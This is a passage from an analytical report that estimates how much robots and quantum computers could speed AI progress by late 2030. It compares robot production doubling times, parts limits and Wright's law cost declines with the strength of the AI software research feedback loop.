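| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |

The doubling time averages about three years but varies widely between types of robot. Without robotic arms, the simple average would be just under two years. The humanoid figure is also a poor guide, because production started from almost nothing.

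Robot production could speed up if robots suddenly became much more useful. During the Second World War, yearly growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25x to 2.8x. Denain and Rivière conclude from the most comparable cases that such a shock speeds up yearly growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. For established types of robot, this would mean doubling in 10 to 16 months, close to the one-year figure.

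Building new factories would delay the increase. A robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas factory, roughly 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. That is a lot of workers for one industry, but few compared with the world's manufacturing workforce.

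Parts are a tighter limit, especially precision reducers. A reducer is a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for

3 million / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

Another type, the cycloidal reducer, leads to the same limit. Manufacturers make 2 million a year and each robot uses four, so they can supply at most 500,000 robots a year, and only if no other industry buys any.

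Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 500,000 is an increase of about 30x, or five doublings. At the observed average of three years per doubling, this would take 15 years. At the hypothesised pace of one year per doubling, it would take five years, and at the recent pace for humanoids, two and a half. By Counterpoint's count, manufacturers shipped over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. At that rate they would ship about 44,000 a year, which is three and a half doublings short of 500,000.

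The limit will probably rise before manufacturers reach it, because reducers can be made without cleanrooms and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Hands with many joints could use up much of the increase, since a complex design might triple the number of reducers per robot.

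In their main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots can suddenly do most manual work. To them, annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids three years later seems clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million seems plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Binder considers these estimates broadly comparable to his model, which has about 20 million robots in existence four years after full automation.

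Banks' forecasts are lower, partly because they don't assume such a leap in ability. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 that manufacturers would ship about 250,000 humanoids in 2030, and Bank of America forecast in 2025 that they would ship a million that year. Starting from 16,000 in 2025, shipments would have to double about every 15 months to meet the first forecast and about every 10 months to meet the second. Both forecasts depend on robots becoming reliable enough for ordinary work.

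### Falling costs

Robot production could accelerate if each generation of robots cost less than the last. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build a plane fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. Many products follow a similar pattern, now called Wright's law. The cost of the Nth unit is

C(N) = C(1) × N^(−b),

where b shows how quickly costs fall. If b is 1/3, each doubling of N reduces the cost by 21%, and three doublings halve it.

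Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable figure for how many doublings it would take to halve the cost of robots, so they estimated one to five from data on other industries. Once the cost halves, the same resources would produce robots twice as fast. If that takes three doublings, and the first doubling of the robot population takes a year, the next four take about 9.5, 7.6, 6 and 4.8 months. All five doublings then take 3.3 years, compared with five years at constant cost.

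This sequence can't continue indefinitely. Its doubling times add up to less than five years, so the formula predicts infinitely many robots by then. Long before that point, energy, land or construction delays would slow the growth. Wright's law is also based on past data, in which production usually grew over many years while researchers improved the product. Making the same number of robots in a much shorter time might not reduce costs as much.

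Some robot prices have already fallen. According to Denain and Rivière, Chinese companies sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics does, with basic models at about $1,600. Simpler designs probably explain some of the difference, so the price gap overstates how far production costs have fallen.

### Chips, raw materials and regulation

The objection most relevant to AI is that chip production might not keep up with the rest of the economy. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, a reader argued that because the chip industry is complex and has long lead times, more spending might not be enough to expand it every year. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the industry could compensate for long lead times by starting more factories at once.

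His reply is stronger for industry in general than for AI. Robots and machine tools can often use older chips, which don't require extreme ultraviolet lithography. AI developers mostly want the newest processors, so they could face a shortage even while the rest of the economy grew quickly. Industry averages can't show whether a few specialised suppliers would limit the supply of those processors.

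Raw materials are a weaker objection. As miners exhaust the best deposits, they must process more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that supplying copper for an economy five times as large would require about twice as much mining equipment per tonne. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in many uses. Oil is scarcer, and the remaining reserves could not support several doublings of the economy. An economy that ran on solar or nuclear power instead would take closer to two years to double. Binder's solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which he agrees is not enough, so doubling on solar power could take longer.

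Growth could also slow if robots can't do every task. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that an economy's growth can switch from accelerating to slowing when it can no longer produce more of one essential input. Binder replies that automation would free people to do the remaining work. If people still had to do one task in 20, moving everyone to that task would let output grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works for jobs people can learn quickly, but it doesn't help much if the remaining tasks need a few thousand lithography specialists who take a decade to train.

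Governments could also restrict robots and factories. Binder argues that construction would then move to places that allowed it, and that no country would want a rival to gain a much larger industrial base. In an interview summarised in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he says output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. Competition may well make a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but local rules can cause long delays. American voters backed several limits on data centres in the 2026 midterm elections, and the governor-elect of Texas wants to pause new approvals. Chip production is harder to move than most industries because it depends on equipment from a few countries. Binder calls a few years' delay a "rounding error" when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but such a delay could last for the whole period covered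 by a forecast of AI progress to 2030.

### What a one-year doubling would mean for AI chips

Even if chip factories doubled every year, the supply of AI compute would not grow much faster than it does now. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5x a year, while the performance a dollar buys rises 1.49x. Spending on chips must therefore be growing about 2.5/1.49 = 1.7x a year, or already doubling every 16 months. If factory output doubled every 12 months and chips kept improving at the same rate, the computing power sold would rise 3x a year instead of 2.5x. After four years, quarterly supply would be twice what it would be on the present trend.

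The greater benefit would come later. AI companies can increase their spending this quickly because they still use a small share of the world's money, electricity and factory capacity. As that share grows, their spending growth will have to slow unless the rest of the economy grows faster. Robots that doubled industrial capacity every year could let compute keep growing at roughly its present rate for many more years.

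## How much faster AI could progress by 2030

Quantum computers and robots together will probably move AI progress ahead by only a few days over the four years to late 2030. If every way robots could speed up AI went unusually well, the gain would be about two and a half months. Over the same period, AI's contribution to AI software could move progress ahead by anywhere from three months to several years.

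### All the routes on one scale

The table converts the gain from each route into months, using the formula for one-off gains and assuming that effective compute grows 15x a year. In the date and share columns, S marks an entry from a published source or company plan, and E marks a rough estimate. All the gains in months are rough estimates.

| Route | Input | Earliest plausible date | Share of the input by 2030 | Low | Central | High |
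|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training on quantum computers | Algorithmic efficiency | After 2040 (E) | None (E) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning with very little memory | Algorithmic efficiency | 2030s (E) | None (E) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated materials | Chip performance | 2029 for first simulations (S), mid-2030s for chips (E) | Under 1% (E) | 0 | 0 | under 0.1 |
| Robot experience as training data | Data | Already in use for robots (S) | A few percent (E) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
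| Self-driving laboratories | Chip performance | After 2030 for new chip materials (E) | Early research only (E) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Robots that build data centres | Computing power | 2028 (E) | At most 14% of the cost (E) | 0 | under 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Robots that build chip factories and more robots | Chips | 2030 (E) | Up to 10% of new chips (E) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | 0 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

The quantum entries are close to zero mainly because the hardware will arrive too late and be too small. Training even a tiny network with the best-developed method would take billions of times as many gates as IBM plans for its Starling quantum computer. The high case for simulated materials is a 1% gain because early results might help chip makers choose between chemicals they already use. The table omits quantum-inspired compression because it runs on ordinary chips.

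Robot data is the most uncertain entry, since nobody appears to have tested whether robot recordings improve a frontier language model. The central case assumes these recordings add 2% to effective compute, and the high case assumes 20%. For laboratories, the high case assumes 5% more computing per dollar from better cooling and process settings. For chip factories, it assumes robots finish some cleanrooms early enough to add 10% to chip supply.

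The high case for data centres shows how the conversion works:

1. Robots become reliable at the end of 2027, and by 2030 they do half the manual work on data centres at no cost. Manual work is at most 14% of the full cost, so this saves 7%. The same money then buys 1/0.93 = 1.075 times as much computing power.
2. A quarter of new sites open six months early. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3x a year, so six months of growth is a factor of √3.3 = 1.82. Total capacity rises by a factor of 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.82 = 1.20.
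3. Together, the two gains multiply computing power by 1.075 × 1.20 = 1.29.
4. The time gained is ln 1.29 / ln 15 = 0.094 years, or 1.1 months.

The second step is the weakest because it assumes chips and power for those sites also arrive six months early. In the central case, robots do 5% of the manual work at half the cost of human workers, and one site in 50 opens three months early. Computing power then rises by about 1%, which brings progress forward by a day and a half.

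### The software loop

AI already helps researchers improve AI software, and Cunningham and eight other economists modelled how strong this feedback is. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The strength of the loop is

f = r × u × c.

Here r is the ratio of the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to that of research effort. Both have grown about 3x a year, so r is 1. The factor u is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. The last factor, c, is the number of ECI points gained when effective compute grows about 2.7x, and is estimated at 6.5.

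If f is greater than 1, capability accelerates even without more people or chips. That requires u to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came with those 16 points, u is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point, and f is 0.56.

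Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the economists call these numbers a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop with f below 1 still speeds up progress. Each gain leads to a further gain f times as large, then another f² times as large, and so on. If people and chips keep growing at their present rates, progress eventually runs

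1 / (1 − f)

times as fast as it would without the loop. At f = 0.56, that is 2.3 times as fast.

Other estimates of researchers' productivity gains are lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI speeds up their work by about 1.55x. Kwa (2026) infers a gain of more than 2x from the amount of code Anthropic produces. He assumes the code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

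Research effort also grows less than researchers' productivity, because research needs computing power as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If AI helps only with that third, f is a third as large.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Estimate from | f | Months gained in four years | Months gained if only labour benefits |
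|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | Redwood Research | 0.18 | 10 | 3 |
| 2x | Kwa, lower bound | 0.28 | 19 | 5 |
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey | 0.56 | 62 | 11 |

These gains are relative to a world where AI doesn't help researchers, so current growth rates may already include some of them. The calculation also ignores the time the loop takes to reach full speed. Even so, the smallest gain, three months, exceeds the combined gain from quantum computers and robots when every route reaches its high case.

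### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic calculated these figures from internal work records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check them.

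People still have to direct and review Claude's work, which takes time, so a 26% share of the work doesn't mean that research goes 26% faster. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If people worked no faster, even infinitely fast agents would shorten those sessions by only about a fifth.

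The amount of code is an even poorer measure of progress. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic made this claim in a filing for its stock market listing, where it also told investors that using Claude internally was "continuously accelerating" its development.

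In July, however, Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Opus 5, did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic also said the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. This is hard to reconcile with progress running 2.3 times as fast, the rate that the fourfold productivity estimate would eventually imply.

In an outside test by METR, reported by The Decoder, six AI models also made only small improvements. The test was based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and each 1% gain took them roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave the models a highly optimised version of the training process and a budget of up to $10,000. The test was demanding because contestants had already found the easiest gains.

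### What forecasters expect

Forecasts for quantum computing often seem to conflict because they are about different events. A manufacturer may forecast when customers can use an error-corrected machine, but a buyer of AI wants to know when such a machine will do a job better than ordinary chips.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | No enterprise AI workload at scale on quantum hardware by 2028 | Sells advice to companies that buy computing |
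| QuEra | A machine with more than 256 logical qubits on Amazon's cloud in 2028 | Sells quantum computers |
| IT leaders in S&P Global's survey | 67% expect material business value from quantum computing within three years | Buyers, many of whom plan to take advice from cloud companies |
| OECD | No widespread commercial use of quantum machine learning within a decade | Advises governments |
| Goldman Sachs | About 250,000 humanoids shipped in 2030 | Serves investors and technology companies |
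| Bank of America | A million humanoids shipped in 2030 | Serves investors and technology companies |
| Forethought | Robots automate chip production after AI automates software and chip research, with no date | Studies rapid AI progress, so its work matters more if such progress is likely |

Gartner (2026) also predicts that AI uses of error-corrected quantum computing will remain in research and development through 2030, because machines will have too few logical qubits to run complete AI algorithms economically. Gartner could be right even if QuEra delivers its machine on time, since 256 logical qubits are far too few to train a large model.

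S&P Global's *Momentum meets innovation* (2026) reports that more than half of the companies it surveyed expect to use quantum computers for machine learning and generative model training. This conflicts more directly with Gartner's view, although the expectation has no date. The survey measures buyers' interest, and most of them have never had a quantum computer to test the idea on.

Robot forecasters mostly predict shipments and say little about what the robots will be able to do. A million humanoids could be used for dancing or collecting training data, with none building data centres. To predict when robots will add to AI progress, forecasters would need to estimate when robots can do varied manual work without an operator and at lower cost than people. In their study of robot production, Denain and Rivière assume this happens at the end of 2027, but as a scenario rather than a prediction.

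### What changes the estimate most

The total depends much more on robots than on quantum computers. Each row below changes one assumption in the central case.

| Assumption | Months of AI progress by late 2030 |
|---|---|
| Central case | 0.1 |
| Error-corrected quantum computers arrive in 2027 | 0.1 |
| Someone finds a far better quantum training algorithm | 0.1 |
| Algorithms improve only as computing power grows | 0.2 |
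| Robot data helps general AI models as much as in the high case | 0.9 |
| Robots become reliable at the end of 2027 | 1.6 |

S&P Global reports that most major manufacturers aim to have error-corrected quantum computers between 2027 and 2030. Even one built in 2027 would come too late to affect chips by 2030, because a new chip material takes years to get from simulation to factory. A delay from 2029 to 2035 therefore wouldn't change the total speedup by 2030.

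However good its training algorithm, a quantum computer would still have to output the trained weights. Measuring 200 logical qubits, the number planned for Starling, gives at most 200 bits per run. A trillion 16-bit weights contain 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so reading them would take at least 80 billion runs. At one second per run, that is about 2,500 years on one machine, or two and a half years on a thousand. A quantum computer could avoid this limit only by supplying much less information that improves training on ordinary chips, and nobody has shown how to do that for a large language model.

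Reliable robots make the largest difference because they could work on data centres that companies already want to build. In this case, data centres and chip factories reach their high values, while robot data stays at its central value. The gain would be smaller if the breakthrough came a year later, since builders would have less time to use the robots. Difficulty getting permission to build could also limit the gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

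### If far more capable AI removes the obstacles

All these estimates assume that quantum computing and robotics keep improving at roughly their present pace. AI systems already write better quantum circuits and help control robots. Far more capable systems might therefore solve the remaining problems quickly. In a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while experienced forecasters gave 8%.

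Such an acceleration would reduce the time gained from the same robots. If effective compute grew three times as fast on a logarithmic scale, it would increase 15³, or about 3,400x, a year instead of 15x. The 1.6 months gained from reliable robots would shrink to about two weeks, because software would deliver the same increase in effective compute much sooner.

Robots would also take longer to have an effect. If AI made them reliable at the start of 2028, companies would still have to build a robot factory and then a data centre, so the first large data centres built by those robots from the start would open in mid-2030 at the earliest. By then, developers could have trained ten new models in succession. For this reason, Forethought expects anyone trying to speed up AI to begin with software and move on to slower methods as the quick gains run out.

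Highly capable AI could first design better error-correcting codes and circuits for quantum computers, but engineers would still have to make the chips, lasers and cooling systems. The AI would also improve the classical methods that quantum computers have to beat.

AI progress would therefore come first, and quantum computing and robotics would add to it later. Robots could eventually matter much more if a shortage of computing power limited software progress. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping once they exceed what the available compute can use. Extra computing power would then speed up AI progress more, and reliable robots would put it almost three months further ahead by late 2030.

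How soon software might reach such a limit is very uncertain. Forethought roughly estimates that software efficiency could still improve by a factor of 10¹², chip technology by 10⁶ and chip production by 10⁵ using energy captured on Earth. If software efficiency grew 27x a year, compared with 3x today, it would reach its estimated limit in about eight years. But Forethought also considers a scenario in which software gains slow after a factor of only 1,000, which would take about two years at that pace. In that scenario, if the acceleration began in 2028, developers would depend on new chips and factories from about 2030, when the first large data centres built by robots could open.
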